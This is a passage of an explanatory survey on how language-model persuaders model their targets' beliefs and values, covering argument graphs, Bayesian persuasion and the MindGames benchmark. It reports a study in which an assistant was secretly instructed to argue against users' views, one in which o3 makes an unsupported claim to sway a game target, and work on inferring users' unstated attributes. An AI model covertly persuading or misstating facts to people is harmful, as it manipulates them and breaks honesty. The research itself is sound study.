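# Opponent modelling in persuasion by language models

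## What it means for a persuader to model its target

Opponent modelling in persuasion means working out what another person believes, doubts and values, and choosing arguments to fit. People do this in ordinary conversation. Researchers now also train language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to do it, and measure whether it makes the models more persuasive. So far, belief modelling helps against simulated targets (programs that play the person), but large trials with people find that knowing about the person in advance adds little.

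Someone who wants a neighbour to eat less meat might describe a factory farm. That may work if the neighbour worries about animals, but it probably won't if he worries about his heart or his grocery bill. *Top Reasons for Eating Less Meat* (GlobeScan, 2025) surveyed 30,216 people in 31 markets about the most important reason, if any, that would lead them to cut down. Health came first with 41%, followed by money (17%), the treatment of animals (15%) and the environment (14%), while 10% said that nothing would. A persuader who always leads with health would therefore choose the most important reason for about four people in ten.

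Matching an argument to what someone cares about seems to help, though knowing what they care about doesn't settle which argument to use. Hopwood, Bleidorn and colleagues (2020), in *Health, environmental, and animal rights motives for vegetarian eating*, asked 739 students how much each motive mattered to them and then showed them flyers for a vegan diet. The more a student cared about animal rights, the better they rated the animal-rights flyer (a correlation of 0.42), and the same was true of the environment (0.45). But caring about health only weakly predicted students' ratings of the health flyer (0.17), and caring about the environment predicted them better (0.32).

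### Beliefs, attitudes and models of other minds

The persuader is the person or program trying to change someone's view, and the target is the one it addresses. Papers often call the target the "persuadee" or "opponent".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. Psychologists treat belief as a matter of degree. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes*, define a belief as a judgement of how probable it is that a thing has some attribute, for instance that lentils are cheap. An attitude is a degree of favour or disfavour towards something, such as the idea of giving up beef. Someone could refute the belief about lentils with a price list, but nothing comparable could refute the attitude. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, describe an attitude as a summary that can draw on beliefs, feelings, memories and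 a person's view of their own past behaviour. They add that people often forget much of what went into the summary once they have formed it.

Values complicate the picture further. Two neighbours may agree that lentils cost less than beef, and only one of them may care.

Premack and Woodruff (1978), psychologists who studied chimpanzees, introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute states such as beliefs, doubts and intentions to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because it yields predictions about behaviour. A persuader that applies this ability to one target forms an opponent model. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes such a model in general terms as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and predicts something about the other party, such as its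 next action, goals or beliefs. For a persuader, the useful predictions concern what the target believes, doubts and values. The word "opponent" comes from early work on chess and other competitive games. It suits persuasion imperfectly, since a persuader and its target may want the same outcome, as a doctor and a patient may.

### Four kinds of knowledge about a target

Discussions of "knowing your audience" run together several things that a persuader might know.

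Suppose the neighbour is 55, male and votes Conservative. These are attributes, which belong to him whatever the topic. Software that builds user profiles looks for this stability. For example, the instructions in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) specify general aspects of the user and exclude one-time statements.

His stated position is narrower. When asked how much he agrees that he should eat less meat, he answers 30 out of 100. A persuader can learn from that number how far the target's opinion has to move, but not why he holds it.

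Several beliefs support his position. He thinks he would lose muscle without meat and that plant-based food costs more. He accepts that cattle warm the climate but doubts that one household matters. Researchers use the term "counterclaims" for claims like these, which count against the persuader's own. Another man of 55 with the same vote and score of 30 might hold none of these beliefs but have no idea how to cook beans. The two men would look identical in a file of attributes and positions, but they need different arguments.

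These beliefs also change during the conversation. Ten minutes in, the neighbour may have conceded the point about muscle and grown more stubborn about cost. His belief state is his current degree of belief in the main claim and in the claims connected with it, and a persuader that tracks it must keep revising its estimate. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) presents a design for a dialogue agent that records the old value and the new one when it detects that a user has changed their mind. The benchmark *HugAgent* (2025) treats inferring a person's belief and predicting how it will update as separate tasks. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods of modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour to keep the problem simple. A persuader can hardly make that assumption, because its purpose is to change the beliefs it is modelling.

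"Personalization", the usual word for giving a persuader such information, obscures these differences. The simplest version in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a participant's initial score from 0 to 100 and the participant's written explanation of it. Other versions added nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. These fuller versions combined attributes, a stated position and whatever supporting beliefs the participant put into words, all collected before the conversation began.

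### Asking, inferring and when to do either

A persuader can learn what a target believes by asking. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this. In its harder condition, the persuader does not know what the target knows or values, and has to find out by asking questions before deciding which facts to disclose. The simplest target, a rule-following program, answers truthfully when asked and volunteers nothing. Planning theory of mind, the paper's term, means finding out another person's mental states through interaction and using them to plan how to change that person's mind.

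A persuader can also infer the target's beliefs from what they say, without asking about them. This is not always necessary. A neighbour will usually explain what puts him off meat-free dinners, though a customer who suspects a sales pitch may not. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, a method for training persuaders, hold that persuasion calls for inference because the two sides are adversaries, which is too strong as a general rule. But asking has a weakness too. If people forget what their attitudes rest on, they may offer a reason they have just thought of, and refuting it may do little to change their attitude.

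A persuader can infer a target's characteristics without the target's cooperation or knowledge. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) had a language model guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from chat histories that a filter had already cleared of disclosures, repeating each guess at twenty points as the history grew. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 attributes that a model may ascribe to its user without saying so, including political orientation, intent and emotional state. The benchmark *IP-Dialog* (2025) is closer to persuasion because it includes a task in which a model must tailor an argument to characteristics the user never stated.

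A guess that the persuader doesn't voice can be wrong, and the target gets no chance to correct it. Some systems therefore label stored information by how strong the evidence for it is. The instructions in *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory system for dialogue agents, distinguish what a user said from what the system inferred. Statements get a score between 0.60 and 0.70 and inferences get one between 0.50 and 0.59, which is a narrow gap for such different evidence. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* uses a much wider range, from 0.9 or more for explicit information down to 0.1 for speculation.

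Whatever its method, a persuader may form its picture of the target before the first argument, using a questionnaire, old conversations or its own list of likely objections. It may also start arguing and adjust to the replies. A canvasser who opens with "What matters most to you here?" is asking early, while a salesman who notices a customer glance at the price tag is inferring late. Early modelling can avoid a wasted opening argument, but it rests on less evidence.

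### Two hard cases

Someone tells a chatbot that he can't afford to change his diet, and it replies with the price of dried lentils. The reply addresses his objection, but a table that paired common objections with stock rebuttals would have produced it too, so the reply alone doesn't show that the chatbot modelled him. Research on animal minds faces the same problem. *Chimpanzee minds*, by the psychologists Povinelli and Vonk, describes how two species could behave very similarly although only one of them also explains that behaviour by mental states. Moore and colleagues make a related distinction between associative theory of mind, which maps cues to likely behaviour, and causal theory of mind, which treats beliefs and desires as the causes of behaviour.

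The chatbot's later behaviour is better evidence. If it has registered that money is the obstacle, it should avoid recommending expensive vegan burgers two turns later, and should predict that the man will balk at a new set of pans. If it recommends the burgers anyway, it has responded to his objection without learning anything about him. Responding to an objection becomes opponent modelling when the objection changes what the persuader predicts about things the target has not yet said. Even then, the chatbot's inner workings remain uncertain. Moore and colleagues caution that limits of memory or planning could also produce the differences in behaviour they look for.

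In the other case, a chatbot learns that its user is a woman of twenty and opens with the suffering of pigs, which happens to be exactly what she cares about. By Albrecht and Stone's broad definition, the chatbot has some kind of model, since it used information about her to make a prediction. But it is a poor model, and it describes young women in general. Hopwood and colleagues checked 207 characteristics across three samples and, in their strictest analysis, found none with a reliable link specific to the animal-rights motive. In their large Dutch sample, being male had a correlation of −0.18 with that motive, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. Guesses about whole populations are also unreliable. Animal welfare and affordability outweighed health as reasons for change in *Public attitudes survey 2025* (2025) by Eating Better, a British campaign alliance, but health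 led by a wide margin in GlobeScan's international figures.

The chatbot would have made the same speech to another woman of the same age who cared only about price. It relied on an attribute and happened to be right, without modelling what she believed. Group averages are still a reasonable first estimate for a persuader that will drop them once the person speaks. HugAgent similarly uses a prediction from demographics alone as a baseline for methods that draw on interviews.

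### Two ways to train a persuader

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous quantity of writing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate chosen examples. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each example pairs a prompt x with a good response y, and training minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to train persuaders on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The method depends heavily on the quality of the examples, and errors can compound when a conversation strays from what they cover. A further worry for opponent modelling is that a model can copy an argument that worked on one person without learning why it suited that person.

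In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward function r(x, y) scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For a persuader, the natural reward is how far the target's agreement rises after a reply. Since measuring this on people for every attempt would be slow and expensive, developers often train a reward model to predict it. Hackenburg and colleagues built one from 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's belief. Their persuader then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, which is simpler than full reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that such a reward is at best a proxy for the real goal, so a model can over-optimise it. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close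 to its starting point. A reward for agreement does not require an opponent model, because if one stock argument raises everybody's score, training will favour that argument.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The basic measurement is the agreement shift, which is the difference between a person's ratings before and after the conversation. On its own it can mislead, because people may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the persuader, such as having just thought about the question. Trials with people therefore add a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults rate political statements on a scale of 0 to 100, and measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is eight percentage points. Everyone may have moved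 a little, or a few people a long way, so this does not mean that eight people in a hundred changed sides.

The instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" alone produced an effect of 8.3 points in these trials, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because ratings are only an indirect measure of behaviour, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) counts signatures on real petitions as well as changes of attitude.

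Other studies report standard deviations, which express a shift relative to the spread of people's answers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved Americans by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. When the researchers recoded one question as a yes-or-no vote, the same conversation shifted the share of people on each side by 21 percentage points.

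The setting mattered far more than the choice of unit. Velez and colleagues also gave people a general-purpose assistant for eight weeks. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view whenever the subject came up naturally. It moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much. That average includes the four in ten users who never encountered the topic.

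## Ways to represent what a target believes

The way a program represents its target's beliefs limits what it can keep track of. A list of the objections a person knows doesn't record how firmly they believe each one, and a set of probabilities can record that but not whether they care. Researchers in formal argumentation, a branch of AI that studies how arguments defeat and defend one another, built opponent models and ran into many of these difficulties well before language models could hold a conversation.

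### Arguments that attack one another

Most of this work starts from a framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An argument graph consists of a set of arguments and a set of attacks from one argument to another. Once the graph is built, the content of the arguments doesn't matter. Under the most cautious of Dung's rules, called "grounded", one accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments they attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats this until nothing changes. A rejected argument can therefore be accepted again if a later argument defeats its attacker.

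In the simplest opponent model, the persuader estimates which part of the graph the target knows. Suppose it has two arguments to use on the neighbour who eats a lot of meat:

- H: Red meat raises the risk of heart disease, so you should eat less of it.
- M: Lentils cost less than beef, so you would save money by eating less meat.

The neighbour may have an answer to either:

- C (attacks H): My last check-up showed that my heart is fine.
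- F (attacks M): My family won't eat lentils, and the substitutes they like cost more than beef.

Judged on the whole graph, both of the persuader's arguments fail, because nothing attacks C or F. But the neighbour may not have both answers. If he has had the check-up and has never priced the substitutes, the persuader should talk about money. If he has priced them but hasn't seen a doctor in years, it should talk about his heart. The persuader can put a probability on each possible neighbour:

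| What the neighbour knows | Heart argument (H) | Money argument (M) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | fails | works | 0.5 |
| F only | works | fails | 0.2 |
| C and F | fails | fails | 0.2 |
| Neither | works | works | 0.1 |

The money argument is the better opening, since it works with probability 0.6 and the heart argument with probability 0.3. Using both in turn works with probability 0.8, because only a neighbour with both answers can resist. A persuader that stored only the separate probabilities of C (0.7) and F (0.4), and treated them as independent, would have estimated 0.72. The table is more informative because it also records which objections tend to occur together.

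A persuader might model more than a target's arguments. Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues (2013), in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, list five components of an opponent model: beliefs, abilities, preferences, objectives and strategy. Most systems cover one or two. Oren and Norman (2010), in *Arguing Using Opponent Models*, represent the opponent's arguments and goals, and choose moves with a variant of minimax, the look-ahead method used in chess programs. Black and Atkinson (2011), in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, model what is important to the recipient, so that two parties can agree on what to do without settling their different preferences.

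Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, give the persuader a nested model of what the target knows, including what the target thinks the persuader knows. This helps the persuader interpret silence. If the neighbour assumes that the persuader has already heard about his check-up, he may not mention it, so his silence would be poor evidence that he has no answer. Rienstra and colleagues also attach probabilities to opponent models, much as in the table, and add "virtual arguments", which stand for objections that the persuader doesn't know but presumes to exist. These additions improved an automated agent's performance in their tests.

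All of this suits a target who reasons by the rules of the argument graph. Such a target drops an argument once he hears an attack he can't answer, and he agrees with the persuader about which arguments attack which others.

### Guessing what the target has not said

A persuader rarely has a full list of the arguments a target knows. Hadjinikolis and colleagues use earlier conversations to infer the missing ones. In their example, someone recommends an Indian restaurant because a chef praised it in the newspaper and, when challenged, adds that the chef won a national award. If another person later cites the newspaper, the persuader can infer that they may well know about the award too.

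Their program therefore builds a second graph, which links arguments that earlier opponents used in the same line of dispute. The weight of the link from X to Y is the number of people who used X and then Y, divided by the number who used X. If two arguments the target has used both point to a third, the program combines the links as if they were independent, so weights of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.7 + 0.4 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.82. Anything the target has said gets a confidence of 1.

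This is a sensible way to use experience, but it needs a lot of it. After a single conversation every link has a weight of 1, which Hadjinikolis and colleagues recognise as the "cold start" problem that other prediction systems share. They also assume that people believe what they say, and their model never removes an argument once it is added. Their experiments on randomly generated graphs support a faster way of estimating the probabilities, but do not show whether the predictions would be right about people.

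A more cautious program can record only what the target has publicly committed to. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) adopts rules of this kind, which Henry Prakken set out in 2006, for debates involving language models. A protocol fixes which moves are legal, and a debate can end when the opponent retracts the original claim. Commitments are easier to verify than beliefs, but also easier to fake, since a target can concede a point just to end the conversation.

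*BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a framework for strategic dialogue, separates whether a statement is true from whether the other party knows it, which a record of commitments doesn't do. It defines a person as knowing a statement if the statement holds in every possible state of the world that he can't tell apart from the actual one. The program estimates the probability that a statement is true and the probability that the listener knows it. To exploit the listener's ignorance, it looks for a statement that is very probably true and very probably unknown to him. To build agreement, it looks for one that they both know.

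This definition helps in deciding what would be news to someone, but it idealizes the human mind. A person who fits it knows everything that follows from what he knows, and he can't "know" anything false, because the actual state is always among those he hasn't ruled out. The model therefore needs some other device, such as a probability, to represent the neighbour's mistaken conviction that he would lose muscle without meat.

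### Winning an argument and changing a mind

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, tested how well argument graphs describe ordinary people. They showed participants dialogues in five stages and asked at each stage how far they agreed with the statements, why, and how the statements were related. Dung's rules allow three verdicts on an argument (accepted, rejected or undecided), but participants used many more degrees of agreement. They also saw attacks that the researchers had not intended and relied on their own knowledge, which they did not always disclose. New and correct information did not necessarily change their beliefs. Polberg and Hunter describe the study as exploratory, but any of these behaviours could lead a persuader to treat an objection as resolved when the target still holds it.

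Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, responded by keeping the graph and dropping the rules about who ought to be convinced. They wanted to predict what people do, so they imposed no standard of rationality. In their model, a target has a probability for every possible set of arguments, and the belief in one argument A is the total probability of the sets that contain it:

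P(A) = Σ P(X), summed over every set X that includes A.

The same sum gives argument C its value of 0.7 in the table above. A value over 0.5 means the target believes the argument to some degree, and a value under 0.5 means they disbelieve it.

Nobody knows these values for a stranger, so Hadoux and colleagues estimated them from other people. They divided 146 arguments about university tuition fees into 13 groups and had 80 people rate each group. They modelled the ratings of each argument with a mixture of beta distributions, flexible curves over the range from 0 to 1. For the argument that everyone should contribute to universities because the whole economy benefits, the best fit combined a component near the middle of the scale, with 85% of the weight, and another concentrated at the extremes, with 15%. An average would have hidden the people who gave extreme ratings, and they are the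 people a persuader most needs to identify.

Hadoux and colleagues also model a target's "concerns", the things the target cares about, because a target can believe an argument and remain unmoved. In their example, a hospital fundraiser stops a passer-by near a university. The passer-by, probably a professor, would accept both that donations pay for cancer research and that they pay for hearing equipment, but is likely to care more about research. The program stores which concerns each argument relates to and how the target ranks them. It predicts the ranking from a short personality test and some personal details, to avoid asking too many questions.

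Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and options for updating an opponent model in persuasion dialogues*, complained that the field lacked clear formal reasons why an opponent model should help. Hadoux and colleagues tested theirs in practice. Participants rated the abolition of England's £9,000 fees on a scale from −3 to 3, chatted with a program that argued against their side, and rated it again. For 126 people the program chose its arguments using the model of beliefs and concerns, and for another 119 it picked applicable counterarguments at random. The average change was 0.162 with the model and 0.139 without it. Only the first change was statistically significant, which the researchers take as evidence for the model. This evidence is weak, because the two averages are almost the same and a significant result beside a non-significant one does not show that they differ.

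The trial is more informative about Dung's rules. In 104 of the 126 conversations, the model-based program countered every objection the participant selected, and so won under those rules. About 56% of these participants moved towards its position, and 37.5% moved away from it. In conversations where every selected objection was countered, the random program had a larger average change than the model-based program (0.203 against 0.165).

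A simpler model of concerns did better in an earlier study. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) asked meat eaters whether they worried more about their health or about the environment and animals. One chatbot then gave twelve arguments that all addressed the chosen concern, while another gave six on each concern. Before and after the chat, participants said whether they would consider eating less meat, on a five-step scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would". The matched arguments raised their answers by an average of 0.64 steps and the mixed ones by 0.20. In a second version, in which the chatbot kept asking "Why do you eat meat then?", the figures were 0.44 and 0.10.

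There were only 50 people per chatbot, and what they said they would consider right after a chat may not affect what they eat. Still, one detail supports separating concerns from beliefs. In the first version, people disagreed with about 3.5 of the twelve arguments whichever chatbot they had. They accepted the arguments that didn't address their concern about as readily as the others, but those arguments had little effect.

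Models of this kind can contain only the arguments that someone has put into them. Participants in the tuition-fee trial chose their objections from a menu, and in 15% of the model-based conversations the participant disagreed with the program but found that none of the listed objections applied. Other chatbots let people type freely. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey, describes one by Chalaguine and Hunter that compares the typed text with a set of crowdsourced arguments and, when nothing matches, gives a default reply based on the user's concerns.

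### Linked beliefs as probabilities

An argument graph shows whether one argument attacks another, but not how strongly beliefs support one another. That strength varies, and a persuader with limited time needs to know it.

Suppose the neighbour holds the claim "I need meat every day", and the persuader wants to weaken it. One belief behind the claim is B, "without meat I would lose muscle". If B is true, he gives the claim a probability of 0.8, and if it is false, 0.3. He is undecided about B, so his probability for the claim is

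(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.55.

The persuader shows him some research on plant protein and his belief in B falls to 0.2. The claim then falls to

(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.40.

The target's belief that most of his friends eat meat every day might have a weaker link to the claim. He gives the claim a probability of 0.6 if this belief is true and 0.5 if it is false. Lowering his probability for the belief from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore lowers his probability for the claim from 0.55 to 0.52. This is a fifth of the effect that the same shift had on the claim when the link was stronger.

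The change in the claim's probability equals the change in the belief's probability multiplied by the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Both cases start from the same numbers, 0.5 for the belief and 0.55 for the claim, so the persuader could not distinguish them with a questionnaire that asked the neighbour how much he agreed with each statement. The persuader has to ask something like "If you were sure you'd keep your muscle, would you still need meat every day?", or observe how the neighbour's agreement with the claim changes when his belief changes.

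A persuader can sometimes lower the claim more by targeting a weakly linked belief than a strongly linked one. If the neighbour is stubborn about muscle and his belief drops only from 0.5 to 0.45, the claim falls by 0.025, slightly less than the 0.03 available from the weakly linked belief. The persuader can also change the link itself. If it leaves B at 0.5 but convinces him that losing a little muscle would hardly matter, so that the 0.8 becomes 0.5, the claim falls to 0.40, the same as when he changed his mind about B.

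When a target has several beliefs and some affect others, the same arithmetic works on a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses such networks for a simulated target. For example, the target's belief that short videos damage attention can affect how strongly it believes that social media make people stupid.

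The calculation requires a coherent target, one who lowers his belief in the claim in proportion when his belief in B falls, and who leaves the link between them unchanged. Real people can concede a premise and keep the conclusion, sometimes by finding a new reason on the spot. If people also forget what their attitudes rest on, as Tormala and Rucker hold, a belief that once strongly supported an attitude may support it very little by the time the persuader addresses that belief.

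### Beliefs, desires and intentions

These probabilities represent only what the neighbour thinks is true. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model also represents what he wants and what he intends to do about it. For example, he believes that lentils are cheap, wants to spend less, and intends to cook them on Monday, so he buys a bag.

*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to persuasion. It treats the target's mind as a chain from belief to desire, intention and action. The persuader sees only the action, which in a conversation is what the target says, so it has to work backwards. It infers the intention from the dialogue so far, the desire from the intention, and the beliefs from both, then picks a strategy, such as giving an example or asking what worries the target most. The paper's method guides a language model through these steps with knowledge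 drawn from earlier experiences.

This model records the target's desire and beliefs in a form that is easy to read. Desire is the target's attitude to the proposal, scored as −1 (negative), 0 (hesitant) or 1 (positive). Beliefs are short sentences, each for or against the proposal. If someone invited to a fitness class says it sounds interesting but she isn't sure it would help, her record has one positive belief, one negative belief and a desire of 0. A negative belief stays on the record until the conversation addresses it.

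This format is more useful to a persuader than a single agreement score because it records the outstanding objection. However, it doesn't record how much that objection matters to the person. Someone with a trivial worry and someone with a decisive one both get a 0 if they also say something favourable. The linked-belief calculation was designed to account for that difference.

BDI also assumes that people are practically rational, meaning that they act on their intentions and form those intentions from what they believe and want. Habit can lead people to act against their intentions, as when someone who sincerely intends to eat less meat orders the usual burger. Even when people are rational in this sense, inferring their beliefs and desires from what they say or do is uncertain. "I'm busy on Saturday" could express a belief about the calendar or a polite lack of interest, and an argument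 about the calendar would not help persuade someone who has no interest.

### Bayesian persuasion

Economists keep the model of the target very simple and ask what evidence a persuader should choose to produce. The standard account, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), uses a prosecutor trying to convince a judge as its main example.

The judge initially believes there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but has to report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works. The judge never convicts without an investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always finds the truth.

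The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation, one that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the investigation reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. A judge who sees a "guilty" report knows it is right half the time. That just meets the standard, so the judge convicts in 60% of cases, although only 30% of the defendants are guilty.

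No other investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60%. The judge's probabilities after the possible reports must average to the starting value of 0.3. If the judge convicts in a share q of cases, and needs a probability of at least 0.5 in each, then q × 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3. In general, the maximum conviction rate is the starting probability divided by the threshold, as long as the threshold is higher.

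The opponent model consists of two numbers, and a mistake in either can lead to fewer convictions. If the judge's real threshold is 0.6, a report that raises the probability of guilt to 0.5 never produces a conviction, and a fully accurate investigation would have served the prosecutor better. The best design for a threshold of 0.6 would have won half the cases.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses the theory to build environments for testing and training language models as persuaders. The theory fits conversation only loosely, because two numbers don't capture why the judge doubts the defendant's guilt or which objection to answer, and someone chatting with a language model has no description of how it selected its evidence.

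That last point matters because the theory makes strong assumptions about the target. The 60% ceiling depends on the judge knowing the investigation's error rate, trusting the report to be truthful and updating exactly as probability theory requires. If the judge took every "guilty" report as proof, the prosecutor could win every case by choosing an investigation that reported everyone guilty.

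## Whether language models find out hidden beliefs without special training

Every opponent model needs information about the target. The table of the neighbour's objections needs probabilities, and the prosecutor has to know what would make the judge convict. A persuader talking to a stranger must collect this information during the conversation. Developers don't usually train language models to do this, though a model may have learned it from human conversations in its training data.

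### What story tests leave out

The classic test of theory of mind is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket passes. Language models can pass written versions, but Moore and colleagues point out that the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them gives the right answer without any notion of what Sally believes. Later studies found that models that passed the original stories gave inconsistent answers when researchers changed the details slightly.

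Such tests also give the model everything that a persuader would have to find out. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) describes the usual format as a fixed story, a question about it and a list of answers, one of them correct. All the relevant facts about Sally are in the story, so the model never has to notice that one is missing and ask for it. The model also doesn't have to use its answer. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues in which models that were good at inferring a character's mental state did not reliably predict what the character would do.

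*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested models on matched pairs of tasks. In one task, the model read a story and answered questions about what the characters believed. In the other, it received a list of beliefs to bring about and had to move people and objects between rooms until the characters held those beliefs. For example, it could give Olivia a false belief about where the coffee machine was by letting her see it in the kitchen, sending her out and then moving it.

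Among the 440 pairs that involved false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly in 84% but produced the required beliefs in only 34%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 81% and 36%. GPT-5 did about equally well at both (77% and 80%) and was the only model to beat the human participants. For most of the stronger models, a good score on the questions was therefore a poor predictor of whether they could act on beliefs. The action tasks were still easier than persuasion in one respect, because the model controlled everything the characters saw and so didn't have to find out what they believed.

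### How MindGames works

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a persuasion game in which the main difficulty is finding out what the other player knows and values. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three attributes, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five, and it likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute.

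One of the scenarios concerns school lunches. Suppose the target likes a healthy school budget and animal welfare, and is indifferent to student choice. In this invented game, brackets mark the four facts that the target doesn't know:

| Proposal | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | rises | (rises) |
| B | (rises) | falls | (rises) |
| C | (falls) | no effect | rises |

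The target gives a proposal one point for raising something it likes and takes one away for lowering it. Facts it doesn't know count for nothing. If two proposals tie for first place, it keeps its earlier choice. The persuader wants it to choose A:

| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A is good for animals | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (tie) |
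| A is good for animals, and C costs the school money | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader can win this game by revealing two particular facts, but loses by revealing everything. All the games have this structure, but which two facts are useful depends on the target's values, which vary from game to game and can be strange. A target that disliked animal welfare would like A less after hearing that A was good for animals. A persuader who started by praising A for student choice would have no effect on the target in the example.

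In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target values and which facts it already knows, so the persuader can win with a single well-chosen message. In the "hidden" condition, which tests planning theory of mind, the persuader sees neither and has to ask the target about them.

Random disclosure rarely succeeds. Of the nine facts, the persuader needs two and must avoid two, and the other five make no difference. If it discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

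(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that the facts it discloses include both useful ones. The result is highest at six facts, where it reaches 7.5%.

A persuader could beat the 7.5% baseline without asking anything. In the school game, it could pick one rival proposal at random and disclose everything about A and that rival. It would win half the time, when it picked C. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline does not rule out simple rules. A score above 7.5% is therefore weaker evidence of planning theory of mind than it looks, though a score near or below 7.5% shows that the persuader isn't using even a good rule of thumb.

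### A target that responds only to facts

Moore and colleagues (2026) tested o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. In the first of three experiments, the target was a rule-following program that gave no information unless asked and always chose the best proposal given its values and the information it had. Another language model, GPT-4o, identified the facts and questions in each message, and the program gave a scripted reply. If a message contained neither, the program replied that it was "a perfectly rational agent", so flattery and emotional appeals had no effect.

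o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The human results came from the 2025 study, in which 124 people played 202 hidden games and 199 revealed ones. Each game allowed the persuader eight messages, and people earned an extra dollar for every success.

When the target's mental states were hidden, o3 succeeded in 6% of games and people in 29%. o3's score was not significantly different from 10%, the researchers' generous estimate of chance. When the mental states were revealed, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. Once o3 knew what the target believed and valued, it could usually work out which facts to disclose. People did no better with the extra information, though individual results varied widely, with some people winning every game they played and others winning none.

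o3 did ask questions in the hidden condition, on average 4.7 per game against 6.1 for people. The larger difference was in how much it gave away. It disclosed 5.3 facts per game and people disclosed 2.5.

In one hidden game about AI policy, o3 began by recommending proposal A because it would speed up development and raise public trust, both of which the target disliked. By the time o3 asked about the target's values, it had made A the target's least favourite proposal. To win the target back, o3 then claimed that A's effect on safety was far larger than its other effects. Effects have no magnitude in the game, and the claim did not change the target's choice.

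The 2025 study found a similar pattern in o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, which disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, as they learned about the target. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

### Human targets

In the second experiment, people played the target and, like the program before them, received assigned values and partial information. They could earn a dollar for making the best choice. Moore and colleagues recruited 152 participants and collected 413 games. They discarded 47 unfinished games and another 182 in which the target's first choice, made before any message arrived, did not fit the assigned values. That left 184 games, with 35 to 62 for each combination of persuader and condition.

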